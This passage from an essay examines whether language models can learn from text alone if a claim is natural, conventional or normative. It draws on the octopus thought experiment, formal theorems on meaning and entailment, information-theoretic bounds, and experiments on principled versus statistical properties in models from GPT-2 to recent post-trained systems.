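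Today's assistants would give A sensible advice about the bear, so the story is a poor guide to how well such systems can answer questions. But the field "remains deeply divided" on whether they understand their answers, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if meaning is only reference, the link between a word and a thing, then what a model learns from text has no meaning unless something creates that link indirectly. If meaning also includes what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object, a model's representations may well carry some meaning. Evidence also suggests that the link is easier to create than the octopus story implies. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points to work in which researchers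 mapped word vectors from language models onto vectors from vision models, closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept. This helps with words for visible things, such as coconuts, but there is no image of wrongness to map the word "wrong" onto.

Knowing what words refer to may matter less for learning whether a claim is natural, conventional or normative than for learning about catapults. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares concepts to the entries of a codebook, and holds that text contains the relations among the entries but not their content. Much of what people know about the status of a claim concerns such relations. For example, an octopus that could not recognise a banknote might still learn that its value depends on what other people will accept. Or suppose that A and B agree by telegraph to end every message with a joke, and agree a month later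 to stop. The octopus has then observed the whole convention, even if it didn't understand the jokes, because everything took place on the cable.

Bender and Koller also warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the truth, since speakers can be mistaken or lying. This matters most for normative claims. If A writes "Eating turtles is wrong", an octopus that recovered her intent perfectly would know what she meant and that she seemed to believe it. Neither the octopus nor B would yet know from this whether eating turtles is wrong.

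### A theorem about assertions

Programs are a clearer case than English. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on Java code, without seeing the programs run, has no information about what the programs do. They concede that published code often includes unit tests, short checks that a piece of code gives the expected result, and that a learner able to interpret these would have partial access to meaning. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) works out how much meaning a learner could acquire from such checks.

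Their learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the surrounding text. The learner must give every expression a representation. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must then be able to tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value there.

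The learner can do this if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, "2+6" is 8 everywhere. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+6", and records the position of the first that does. The search must end, because "2+6" equals itself. The learner records the same position for "8", because the same string is the first to equal it.

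Learning from an oracle's answers about whether expressions have the same value fails for a family of languages, each with a hidden number m that may be infinite. Programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than m. If m is infinite, the check is true for every n, so its value always matches that of the word "True". Suppose the learner asks whether the two values match at n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000, and the oracle says they do each time. These answers fit an infinite m, but they also fit m = 1,001, where the values differ from n = 1,001 onwards. For any finite list of questions, some finite m would produce the same answers as an infinite m, so no learner can handle the whole family.

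The proof makes the demanding assumption that the learner must be right in every context, for every possible m, after finitely many questions. If somebody tells it m, the problem disappears. If n can be at most a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough, because each can halve the range where m might lie. Merrill and colleagues suspect that a similar result holds for natural languages but do not claim to have proved it. The same difficulty also arises outside text. A chemist who has boiled water a thousand times has seen only finitely many cases, and they fit both a law without exceptions and a law with an exception she hasn't reached.

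A result in their appendix bears more directly on the question of status. A large body of text mixes authors with different beliefs, so Merrill and colleagues consider an oracle that counts two sentences as equivalent if at least one author would. Take the sentences "Swearing is immoral" and "Swearing is impolite", and two populations of two authors each. In the first population, both authors think both sentences are false. In the second, one author thinks both are false, while the other thinks swearing is impolite but not immoral. Each population contains an author who gives the sentences the same truth value, so the oracle answers "equivalent" both times. The learner could not tell which population it is dealing with even if it asked infinitely many questions.

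The argument that mixed text hides the difference between manners and morals depends on an oracle that discards all information about who believes what and how many people believe it. Real text keeps much of this information, if only because sentences by the same author usually appear next to each other.

### Principled and statistical properties

The psychologist Sandeep Prasada studied sentences such as "Tigers are striped" and "Cars have radios". Both are generally true and have the same grammar, but people think that tigers have stripes because they are tigers, and that most cars merely happen to have radios. Prasada calls the first kind of connection principled and the second statistical. *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2006) reports six experiments whose results suggest that people represent this difference.

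Because nothing in the sentences marks the difference, Prasada and other psychologists concluded that nobody could learn it by association, by picking up which things go together and how often. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, trace their claim through the literature, including Prasada's later suggestion that an associative mechanism could not even represent the difference. Their claim is the closest published one to the step from premises 2 and 3 to the conclusion.

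The claim concerns a different distinction from the one between natural, conventional and normative claims. Aeroplanes, for example, have wings in the principled sense, although engineers put the wings there. The inference also has a gap, because a learner might find the difference across millions of sentences even though one sentence does not mark it. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 does draw the distinction, though smaller models failed.

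### The first three premises

Premise 1 is nearly right about base models. A network's design and starting values also influence what it learns, which is why Krestnikov's largest network could modestly favor correct solutions over random errors that were just as frequent. But such tendencies don't depend on what makes the claims in the training text true. Premise 1 is wrong about most assistants, because their post-training adds human judgments and often images.

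Premise 2 is true of single sentences. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, show what follows when a reader has nothing else. Let M be what the speaker means, U the utterance and C the context. H(M | U) is the uncertainty about M, in bits, that remains after hearing U. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even in context, and the second is what the context would have cleared up. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone satisfies

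p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(k − 1),

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). We can apply this to status by letting M be one of natural, conventional and normative. If a bare sentence left all three equally likely, H(M | U) would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the formula would limit p to one third, which is what guessing achieves.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and they did so in 20.3% of the lines. A simple rule, which reads off the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. Classifiers using the hidden states of models with up to 14 billion parameters did little better, and all stayed below the theoretical ceiling of about 93%.

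The models received each line without the scene or the preceding dialogue. But language models train on whole documents, so they can use any context written there, such as "by law" or "in those days". The formula limits what a reader can learn from one sentence, but it does not settle how much information a large collection of texts contains.

Premise 3 contrasts what people say with why a claim holds, but the second can influence the first. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a striking example. Imagine speakers who pick each sentence at random from all those they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by y. Then x entails y if and only if

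p(xy) = p(xx).

Everyone who believes "I have two cats" also believes "I have a cat", so after the first sentence a speaker is as likely to say the second as to repeat herself. "I have an orange cat" is less likely, because some owners of two cats have no orange one. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen derived a similar equation for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. So in principle, one could infer logical relations from how often sentences occur together, even if no sentence states those relations. But they estimate that testing ten-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10¹⁷ sentences, some ten million times the training text of GPT-3, so a model would have to generalise from much less.

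*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the equation on real models. The equation detected entailment better than chance on every broad collection of sentence pairs, but with the sign reversed. The theory implies that people avoid saying what already follows from their words, yet the models rated such sentences as more likely than others. The reason may be that people repeat themselves, for example to explain. In real text, between 0.24% of sentences (in Wikipedia) and 1.88% (in a collection of news articles) followed from the five sentences before them, whereas the theory implies fewer than one in 10,000. The models had learned how people really write, which is some evidence that frequencies carry more information than premise 3 allows.

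However, the theorem does not connect text with the truth. An ideal model's probability for a text is an average over the belief states of the people who might have written it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen point out that the speakers they assume need only say what they believe. If every author believed that whales are fish, the equation would still hold.

### When two hypotheses produce the same text

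Premise 4 can be made exact. Let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses about what makes a claim true, and suppose that every possible body of text t is equally probable under both:

P(t | H₁) = P(t | H₂)

The probability of the next token is the probability of the text with that token added, divided by the probability of the text without it. Both numbers are the same under the two hypotheses, so

P(next token | tokens so far, H₁) = P(next token | tokens so far, H₂).

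The best predictor is therefore the same whichever hypothesis is true, and the training program has no reason to produce a different model. A cleverer reader would fare no better. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H₁ | t) / P(H₂ | t) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(t | H₁) / P(t | H₂)].

The last fraction is 1, so someone who starts out thinking H₁ is three times as likely as H₂ will still think so after reading everything ever written. A researcher can't solve this with a probe either, because to train one that separates claims true under H₁ from claims true under H₂, she has to supply the information herself by labeling the examples.

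Unlike the theorem about hidden numbers, this argument needs no assumptions about how the learner works. But it requires the two probabilities to be equal, and premise 4 is only that they could be. Whether they are equal depends on which two hypotheses are being compared.

Suppose we want to know whether people in some country drive on the right by convention or because driving on the left is somehow impossible. Take ten independent accounts of travel abroad. If it is a convention, let each account have a probability of 0.2 of mentioning traffic on the left. If it is a natural fact, let that probability be 0.01, to allow for mistakes and jokes. Three of the ten mention it. The ratio of the two probabilities is

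(0.2 / 0.01)³ × (0.8 / 0.99)⁷ ≈ 1,800,

so the accounts favour convention by about 1,800 to 1. The numbers are invented, but with any reasonable ones the two hypotheses predict different text, because practices vary and writers report it.

Variation from place to place doesn't prove that something is a convention. People also write that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, but the boiling point depends on air pressure, not on which country the mountains are in. To tell whether a difference is conventional, a reader has to notice what it depends on.

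Premise 4 also tends to fail for conventional facts for a deeper reason. These facts hold because people accept something, and what people accept shapes much of what they write. If everyone stopped accepting the euro tomorrow, newspapers would almost certainly report it. The exceptions are cases like Burge's isolated society, whose members have never encountered an alternative to their language. Their writings might be the same whether or not another language was possible.

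Moral claims are different, because the same body of text may well be equally probable under moral realism and error theory. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone accepts. According to the error theory of the philosopher J. L. Mackie, moral claims are attempts to state such facts, but there are none, so "Cruelty is wrong" is false. Error theorists still accept that people are horrified by cruelty, punish it and teach their children to avoid it. They can explain all this by sympathy, upbringing and the advantages of cooperation, and realists can accept the same explanation. Both would therefore expect the same novels, court records and advice to parents, and even the same philosophy articles for and against realism.

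Some realists object that moral facts have effects. They say the injustice of slavery helps to explain why people rebelled against it, and so helps to explain the pamphlets they wrote. The error theorist will answer that whippings, hunger and broken families are enough to explain the rebellions, so she expects the same pamphlets. To distinguish the two theories by their effects on text, the realist would have to name something that people write only because slavery was unjust, and not just because of the suffering it caused. Such an example is hard to find, and a realist who thinks injustice simply consists in such suffering has no reason to look for one.

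A better objection is that moral truths may be necessary, and necessary truths can be worked out by reasoning. People can check whether seven is prime by trying to divide it by smaller numbers, and a model that had learned division from textbooks could do the same. If philosophers can settle by argument whether cruelty is wrong, a model that had learned to reason well from text could perhaps settle it too, even if people would have written the same text either way. This possibility remains rather theoretical, since philosophers have not settled the matter among themselves.

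### Treated status and actual status

The argument concludes that a model cannot learn the status of claims, but "status" can mean two things. A claim's actual status is whether it is natural, conventional or normative. Its treated status is the status people give it in what they say and do. For instance, people treat a claim as conventional if they think a vote could change it, and as natural if they test it in a laboratory.

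The argument does not rule out a model learning treated status. Realists and error theorists would both expect people to go on condemning torture in a country that permits it, and to drop their objection to talking in class once the teacher allows it, so observing this behaviour doesn't help to choose between the two theories. But the pattern appears in text, and a model can use it to predict text well.

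Actual status is harder to learn than treated status, and how much harder depends on the claim. For most natural and conventional facts, text is good evidence of actual status too, provided that it comes from enough places and periods. Without that variety, a model may learn only the treated status. For example, a model that had read only the chronicles of a kingdom where everyone believed that God had appointed the royal family would learn to write about the king's authority as a fact that no human decision could alter. If it also read accounts of republics and of revolutions abroad, it could learn that his authority depends on his subjects. For "Cruelty is wrong", we don't know which texts to add, because nobody knows how people in a world without moral facts would write differently from people in a world with them.

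### Readers who depend on testimony

Most people learned from other people's words that water is H₂O, that the Japanese drive on the left, and that the Romans kept slaves. If learning from text is not enough for a language model, much of human knowledge seems to lack an adequate basis too.

One answer is that people come to books with experience. A reader who has tasted salt and been interrupted knows what an author is writing about. People can also test claims. A child who doubts that salt dissolves can stir some into water, and one who doubts that interrupting is rude can interrupt and see how others react. The salt dissolves no matter who is present, but whether the child is scolded depends on who is there. Pretraining gives a model descriptions of such experiments, but the model doesn't choose any to perform or get a reaction from other people.

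Bender and Koller cite evidence that this kind of contact matters to children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from recordings. They conclude that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. But these are studies of children, and we can infer little from them about what a very different learner could extract from text with far more words than any child will ever hear.

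Perception and action help in telling natural facts from conventional ones, though perhaps the advantage is one of degree. A person can run a few experiments and choose the ones that would settle her doubts, whereas a model has other people's reports of millions of experiments, which may not include the one it needs.

A person's advantage over the model largely disappears when the choice is between realism and error theory. Parents scold a child for hurting the cat whether or not there are moral facts, and the child feels equally ashamed. Even if t includes everything a person sees, does and suffers, as well as everything she reads, it may still be equally probable under both theories. If so, a lifetime of praise and punishment should not change her odds between them, and the model's lack of a body doesn't deprive it of any evidence on this question.

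## The traces that the difference leaves in text

People write differently about claims that they treat differently, even if no text can show whether moral facts exist. Someone who writes "Cars keep to the left" may well add "in Britain", but hardly anybody adds it to "Lead is poisonous". The argument that a model can learn a claim's kind from text starts from such habits. If people continue, justify, dispute and revise natural, conventional and normative claims in different ways, then a claim's kind helps to predict the words around it. Training favours whatever helps prediction, so it should push a model to learn to tell the kinds apart.

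The model would learn whether writers treat a claim as natural, conventional or normative. For most natural and conventional facts, that is also a fair guide to which kind of claim it actually is. How strongly training favors learning the distinction depends on how often writers treat the three kinds differently in text, and on whether a model could predict those habits equally well in a simpler way.

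### The cues

The table gives words that might plausibly accompany three claims, one of each kind.

| Cue | Lead is poisonous | Cars keep to the left | Torturing prisoners is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "above a certain dose" (a condition, rarely a country) | "in Britain" | "in any country" |
| Date | "as Roman engineers suspected" | "in Samoa since 2009" | "and always was" |
| Enactment and repeal | "so the government banned it from paint" | "until Parliament changes the rule" | "although the king had authorised it" |
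| "Because" | "because it disrupts enzymes" | "because the law requires it" | "because it makes them suffer" |
| Counterfactual | "whether or not you believe it" | "but if the law changed, we would keep right" | "even if it were legal" |
| Blame and apology | "The landlord knew, and left the pipes in" | "Sorry, I'm used to the other side" | "I can never forgive them" |
| Measurement and citation | a blood test or a medical study | the Highway Code | a prisoner's account or a moral principle |
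| Disagreement | "Then test the water" | "Not where I come from" | "How can you defend that?" |

Verbs such as "repeal" and "abolish" mark a convention more reliably than a place or a date does, because their objects are nearly always things that people set up. Parliament can repeal a ban on lead paint, but it cannot repeal the toxicity of lead. A date can also appear in a statement of natural fact, such as "The lake has been dry since 1967." When writers use these verbs near a moral claim, they usually mean the law, and they often go on to judge the law itself, as in "Parliament abolished flogging, and not before time."

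A "because" clause tends to give a mechanism after a natural claim, a rule or other people's behaviour after a conventional one, and the effect on somebody after a moral one. Some evidence suggests that people also support different sorts of claim at different rates. *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments* describes 731 public comments about American rules for debt collection. Annotators classified each sentence or clause, for example as a fact, a value judgment or a policy proposal, and marked which ones supported which. The commenters supported 51% of their policy proposals ("They should not be allowed to contact anyone…") but only 28% of their value judgments, and they supported facts even less often. These differences may have little to do with whether a claim is natural, conventional or normative, since Park and Cardie point out that a proposal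 is often the main claim of a comment, so the other sentences tend to support it.

Counterfactuals bear most directly on whether a claim's truth depends on people accepting it, since they describe what would remain true if people stopped. They are probably among the rarest cues. Nobody writes that lead would be poisonous even if Parliament denied it, except to contrast lead with something else. "Even if it were legal" occurs mainly where somebody has suggested that legality decides whether an act is wrong.

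Blame can appear near any kind of claim, because people also blame each other for ignoring natural facts. Excuses distinguish the kinds of claim better. "I'm not from here" excuses a driver who drifts to the wrong side of an empty road or a guest who keeps his shoes on, but it does not excuse a torturer.

Writers cite sources for both natural and conventional facts, but the sources play different roles. One of Park and Cardie's commenters wrote that Illinois has a law against faking caller ID, and linked to the statute. The statute is part of what makes the claim true. A toxicology paper only provides evidence that lead is poisonous, since lead was poisonous before anyone studied it.

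People who disagree about the properties of lead expect a test to show that one of them is wrong. Two people who disagree about which side of the road cars drive on may find that they were thinking of different countries and were both right. People who disagree about torture can agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether it was wrong, and they are more likely to accuse each other of callousness than of ignorance.

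### What one cue is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all claims are conventional and half are natural, and that the phrase "in other countries" follows a conventional claim with probability 0.02 and a natural one with probability 0.0005. The phrase is then 40 times as likely after a conventional claim, so a reader who sees it once after a claim should be about 98% sure that the claim is conventional.

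The gain in prediction is far smaller. If a model correctly assigns probability p to an event, its average loss on that event is again H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

A model that does not know the kind of a claim can do no better than to expect the phrase at its overall rate:

p = ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.0005 = 0.01025, which gives H(0.01025) = 0.0824 bits.

A model that knows the kind uses the right rate each time:

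½ × H(0.02) + ½ × H(0.0005) = ½ × 0.1414 + ½ × 0.0062 = 0.0738 bits.

So knowing the kind saves about 0.0086 bits per claim. The saving is small because the phrase is missing after 99 claims in 100, and in those cases knowing the kind hardly changes the prediction. In the artificial world of Ravfogel and colleagues, detecting that an example was truthful could save up to one bit, more than a hundred times as much.

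A model could also reach the same average loss without any notion of convention, by memorising that "in other countries" follows the claim about bishops at a rate of 0.02, the claim about salt at a rate of 0.0005, and so on for every claim in its training data. Memorising uses up parameters, but large models have plenty, and the small networks in Ravfogel and colleagues' study memorised individual facts before they developed anything more general.

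A general category therefore improves prediction only for claims that are rare or absent in the training text. For example, a novel might be set on an island where the eldest daughter inherits the boat, a claim for which the model has no stored rates. If the next page mentions that the council changed the custom after a bad winter, a model with the general category can classify the rule as conventional. It can then assign a higher probability to text in which neighbouring islands have other rules and strangers break this one without being punished. If the remark about the council also favours "conventional" by 40 to 1, the probability of a later "in other countries" should rise from 0.01025 to 0.0195, nearly the full rate for conventional claims. The category helps only because claims that people can repeal are also more likely than others to vary from place to place.

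Models encounter rare claims often enough for this to matter. Merrill and colleagues note that longer strings appear rarely, if at all, even in a large corpus, so a model often has to predict what follows a sentence it has never seen. But people can express the same claim in many sentences, and a model that recognises a familiar claim in new words can still use the rate it has stored for that claim.

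### What the entailment results add

For one abstract relation, entailment, traces in text are enough in principle, as Merrill and colleagues proved in 2022. The more realistic version of their proof concerns what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described principles of cooperative conversation. Such a speaker, with beliefs w, produces a text z with a probability proportional to

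exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)).

Here I(z; w) is the information that z gives a listener about w, c(z) is the cost of the text, for example its length, and α is the weight that the speaker puts on being informative. The listener takes in everything at once, so a sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said adds no information. Under these assumptions, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

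where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares how often a speaker who has said x adds y with how often she stops. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has said y. If x entails y, adding y after x is as useless as saying y twice, so the two ratios match. A later correction to the paper added an exception, because the ratios can also match for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

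Merrill and colleagues tested the equation on an artificial language with three possible states of the world and seven utterances. Even very simple models, trained on up to ten million texts from simulated Gricean speakers, separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance. A model that predicted each utterance from the two before it did better than one that counted whole texts. Some ability to generalise from short stretches of text therefore reduced the data needed.

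An appendix to the same paper contains a more general theorem, which is closer to the question of status. It covers any relation between two sentences that depends on their meanings. An ideal model's probabilities determine whether the relation holds if, and only if, any two assignments of meaning that disagree about it also differ in the probability of at least one text. The "only if" half matches the argument that identical text cannot separate two hypotheses. The "if" half is the positive argument in its most general form. If we extend it from relations between sentences to the status of a claim, any difference in what people write, however small, would be enough for an ideal model's probabilities to determine that status. However, the proof gives no method for finding the answer, and according to the paper there may be no efficient method, or none that a computer could carry out.

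In the 2024 follow-up, where real models passed the entailment test only with its sign reversed, Merrill and colleagues also report that better language models generally did better on the reversed test. During the training of one 12-billion-parameter model, its scores on three collections of sentence pairs rose sharply together after about a billion tokens. However, the original direction worked better for pairs that depended on "and" and "or".

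To explain the reversal, they looked at entailed sentences in real documents. About 44% repeated something and 36% were summaries or conclusions. They first considered that speakers might repeat themselves in case a listener misses something, but a test that corrected for this still worked only in reverse. They think a more promising explanation is that people often state a conclusion after the reasons for it, since the reasons make it easier to take in. This explanation does not yet predict the exceptions, and the models' errors in estimating probabilities might also be a cause.

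The list of cues above could be wrong in the same way. A British author writing for British readers has no need to add "in Britain" to a conventional claim, so the most familiar conventions may have the fewest qualifiers. A model can learn whichever pattern writers follow, but a researcher who searches text for the expected cues may misjudge how much there is to learn.

### How annotators sorted everyday rules

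*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is a large collection of text with labels that resemble the distinction between morals and conventions. It draws on 104,000 everyday situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two internet forums. On one of the forums, people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, so it contains a lot of blame and excuses. Paid workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb inspired by the situations, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". They were instructed to write the basics of good and bad behaviour, as they would explain them to a five-year-old.

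Annotators sorted the rules into four categories:

- Morality or ethics covers principles of right and wrong conduct, for example that it is wrong to turn your back on friends who need help.
- Social norms are a society's standards of appropriate behaviour, for example that it is good to shake hands with your opponent after losing.
- Advice concerns prudent behaviour, such as taking the medicine that a doctor prescribes.
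- "It is what it is" describes how things are, and the example is "It is nice to be tall".

Annotators could choose all four categories or none, although the instructions encouraged them to pick the best one or two. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the lines between the categories are not always clear. In one check, which gives a rough idea of agreement, people judged whether the annotators' labels fitted a random sample of rules from the collection. The category labels scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Labels for whether an action is something a person does or something that happens to them scored 0.90.

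In the same evaluation, Forbes and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, on labelled examples to write rules of a requested category. Its rules scored 0.71 for matching the category, compared with 0.67 for the same network without pretraining and 0.59 for rules chosen at random. Most of the gain over chance therefore came from the labelled examples, not from pretraining. Pretraining did make the rules much more relevant to the situation, raising their relevance score from 1.35 to 2.65 out of 3. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about what larger models learn.

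The categories also differ from the natural, conventional and normative ones. "It is nice to be tall" calls something good, so it is a normative claim, even though it belongs to the most descriptive category. No category covers conventional facts, such as how bishops move in chess. The labels also record how a particular group treats the rules. Of the 137 workers, 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

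### Objections

These cues are rare, but that mostly limits how much a model gains per claim, and the number of claims is enormous. In Park and Cardie's comments, only 32 of the 4,931 sentences and clauses were references to a source, and the annotators marked only 46 of 1,220 supporting links as evidence and the rest as reasons. But developers now train models on trillions of tokens. If two trillion tokens contained one claim per thousand, the invented rates above would give about 20 million occurrences of "in other countries". The phrase's absence is informative too. If a claim appears 100 times and the phrase never follows it, the odds shift towards "natural" by about 7 to 1. Some authors also state a claim's status outright, for example by explaining in a physics textbook that the direction of electric current is a convention.

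A more serious worry is that writers mix norm reports with endorsements. Forbes and colleagues describe their rules as descriptive cultural norms, yet the workers wrote each one as a judgment, so it is unclear whether a rule reports a norm or endorses it. Park and Cardie's annotators also often disagreed about whether a sentence stated a fact or a value. In one example, which begins "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process", the writer both reports what the rules permit and deplores it. Overall agreement on the type of a claim was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people with instructions and the whole comment disagree this often, the text may not settle which reading the author intended.

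Models can rely heavily on a few words to tell whether a question is normative or descriptive. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compares answers to two questions about who gets what. One tells the model it is the sole decision maker and asks what each person should get, while the other asks what each is most likely to get in the real world. Removing "should" changed the gap between the answers by less than 0.03 on average, because "sole decision maker" was enough to signal a normative question. Removing "likely" reduced the gap by 0.16 to 0.28 for Qwen and several Claude models, and from 0.51 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Without "likely", models tended to interpret "what does each get?" as a question about what is fair. Post-training may have encouraged that interpretation, so we can't infer how a base model would interpret the same words. Still, the result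 suggests that a report with no explicit marker is easy to mistake for an endorsement.

The cues also follow topic. Writers compare countries when they discuss money and traffic, cite measurements when they discuss chemicals, and assign blame when they discuss violence. A model might learn these habits topic by topic without learning what the claims about money and traffic have in common. In the invented example, suppose the topic of a claim matches its kind 90% of the time, and the phrase depends only on the kind. Knowing the topic alone then saves 0.0049 of the 0.0086 bits. The remaining 0.0037 bits come from claims whose kind is unusual for their topic. "This coin weighs nine grams" is a natural claim about money, and a model that relied on topic would overestimate the probability that "in other countries" comes next. Such claims create some training pressure to learn more than topic,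 but less than the original calculation suggested.

There is evidence that models encode a related property, whether a fact changes over time, and not only the fact's topic. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) covers 35 types of fact, some that change, such as the team a footballer plays for, and some that stay fixed, such as which countries share a border. Fierro and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of six models for some types of fact and tested them on other types. When both the changing and the fixed facts could have several correct answers, the probes were right in 74 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the words of the sentence templates reached 60%. How often the people and places appear in text did not explain the results either, although Fierro and colleagues could only estimate this.

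Most of the models also revised changing facts more readily than fixed ones. When a prompt began with "Imagine that" and stated a new answer, the base model Falcon repeated that answer for 61% of the changing facts and 38 to 45% of the fixed ones. The original LLaMA repeated the new answer more often for fixed facts than for changing ones.

A model trained on shuffled documents can learn which kinds of facts tend to change over time, even though few sentences state this. But change over time is only loosely related to convention. A footballer's home address can change although no convention is involved. Who won the 1966 World Cup depends entirely on the rules of football, yet that fact will stay the same.

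## Whether models tell what happens to be so from what must be so

England's win in the 1966 World Cup final can no longer change, but West Germany could have won. Seven had to be prime. The first fact is contingent and the second is necessary. Conventional facts are all contingent, so a model that can't tell contingent claims from necessary ones has not fully learned what a convention is. But not all contingent facts are conventional. For example, the Earth could have had two moons, but the number it has is not a convention.

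The experiments that come closest to testing this distinction are about two others. One is between properties that belong to a kind of thing and those that are merely common among its members, and the other is between unlikely and impossible events.

### Wings and passengers

"Airplanes have wings" and "Airplanes have passengers" are both generally true. When Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan asked people to rate such sentences from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), the first scored 2.9 on average and the second 1.8. Adding "Because they are airplanes" to the front lowered the score for wings only to 2.6 but the score for passengers to 0.6. An airplane has wings because it is an airplane, but it has passengers because an airline sold tickets. Prasada calls having wings a principled property of airplanes and having passengers a statistical one.

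The study used 208 statements about animals, people and objects, and 84 participants from the United States. Besides answering the plain question and the "because" question, participants rated how common each property is (its prevalence) and how strongly it suggests the thing in question (its cue validity). Principled properties tend to be more common, so someone who only kept track of how many planes have wings and how many have passengers would seem to draw Prasada's distinction without understanding it. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan therefore predicted each statement's type from its truth rating and its prevalence together, to test whether the truth rating adds information beyond prevalence. People's "because" ratings predicted the type almost as well with prevalence included as without it.

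The six older models in the study, which include BERT and GPT-2, have between 11 and 125 million parameters and cannot usefully answer questions. The researchers instead measured the cosine similarity between the vector for a noun, such as "airplanes", and the vector for a property, such as "have wings". This similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors for principled properties were closer to their nouns than the vectors for statistical ones. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for prevalence, and it stayed marginally above zero only in ALBERT.

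GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same "because" question as the human participants, 15 times for each statement. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely predicted the type of property (t = 2.05), while GPT-4's clearly did (t = 5.18). The t value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat an effect with a t value below about 2 as indistinguishable from zero. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan also compared people's and models' judgments item by item, for dogs, trampolines, trumpets and so on. The correlations were .21 to .28 for BERT and its relatives, .49 for GPT-3.5 and .61 for GPT-4.

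They conclude that the distinction can in principle be learned from language alone, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The older models were not given the "because" question. They were measured by cosine similarity, which cannot fall when "because they are airplanes" is added to the sentence, so they did not fail the task that people and GPT-4 passed. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fairer, since both answered the same prompt, but OpenAI had post-trained both and has not published their size or training data. It seems unlikely that human raters corrected many statements about aeroplanes, so post-training may have taught GPT-4 to answer such questions more than it taught the distinction itself. Without a test of the base model, this is a guess. A preprint of the paper appeared in July 2026, but the work dates from 2024 and includes no newer model.

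### Newer models and a harder contrast

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a similar test, run in October 2026 on twelve more recent models, all post-trained. They used 84 statements that Prasada and other psychologists had sorted into seven types. Instead of the "because" question, they asked each model to rate how characteristic each property was, from −3 to +3. Their prompt explained that some properties are characteristic of a kind while others are merely common among its members. This makes the test easier in one respect, because the prompt states the distinction the model is supposed to draw.

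All twelve models rated the principled types higher than the rest, by margins ranging from about one point for OLMo-3-7B to almost five for Gemini-3.8-Flash. As in the older study, though, prevalence could explain much of this. Abassy and colleagues therefore singled out two types for which prevalence would predict the opposite result. One covers principled properties that only some members of a kind have, as in "Ducks lay eggs" (drakes don't), and the other covers statistical properties that most members have, as in "Cars have radios". People judge these principled properties slightly less common than the statistical ones (69% against 74%), so a model that went by prevalence would rate them as less characteristic.

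After the researchers controlled for each model's own estimates of prevalence, seven of the twelve models still rated properties like laying eggs as more characteristic. The two newest, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, did so by more than three points. Size alone does not explain which models passed. Qwen2.5-7B passed, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times as large, rated these properties about a point less characteristic. With only twelve statements of each type, a model that draws the distinction weakly could also fail by chance.

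Abassy and colleagues then intervened in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. They found a direction for "characteristic" in the hidden states, while holding prevalence and four other factors constant, and added it as the model read a question about how acceptable a statement was. Adding a standard amount raised the acceptability rating in all six models, by between 0.18 and 1.52 points. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.11. They also tried changes no larger than the differences that occur between actual statements, by moving the least characteristic items to the position of highly characteristic ones along this direction. The effect was then 0.4 points or less, and it vanished in one model. So these models probably use something like characteristicness when they judge a statement, though not very much. Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest increase from the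 standard amount, but it had failed the contrast between ducks and cars, so it is uncertain whether its direction represents exactly what Prasada had in mind.

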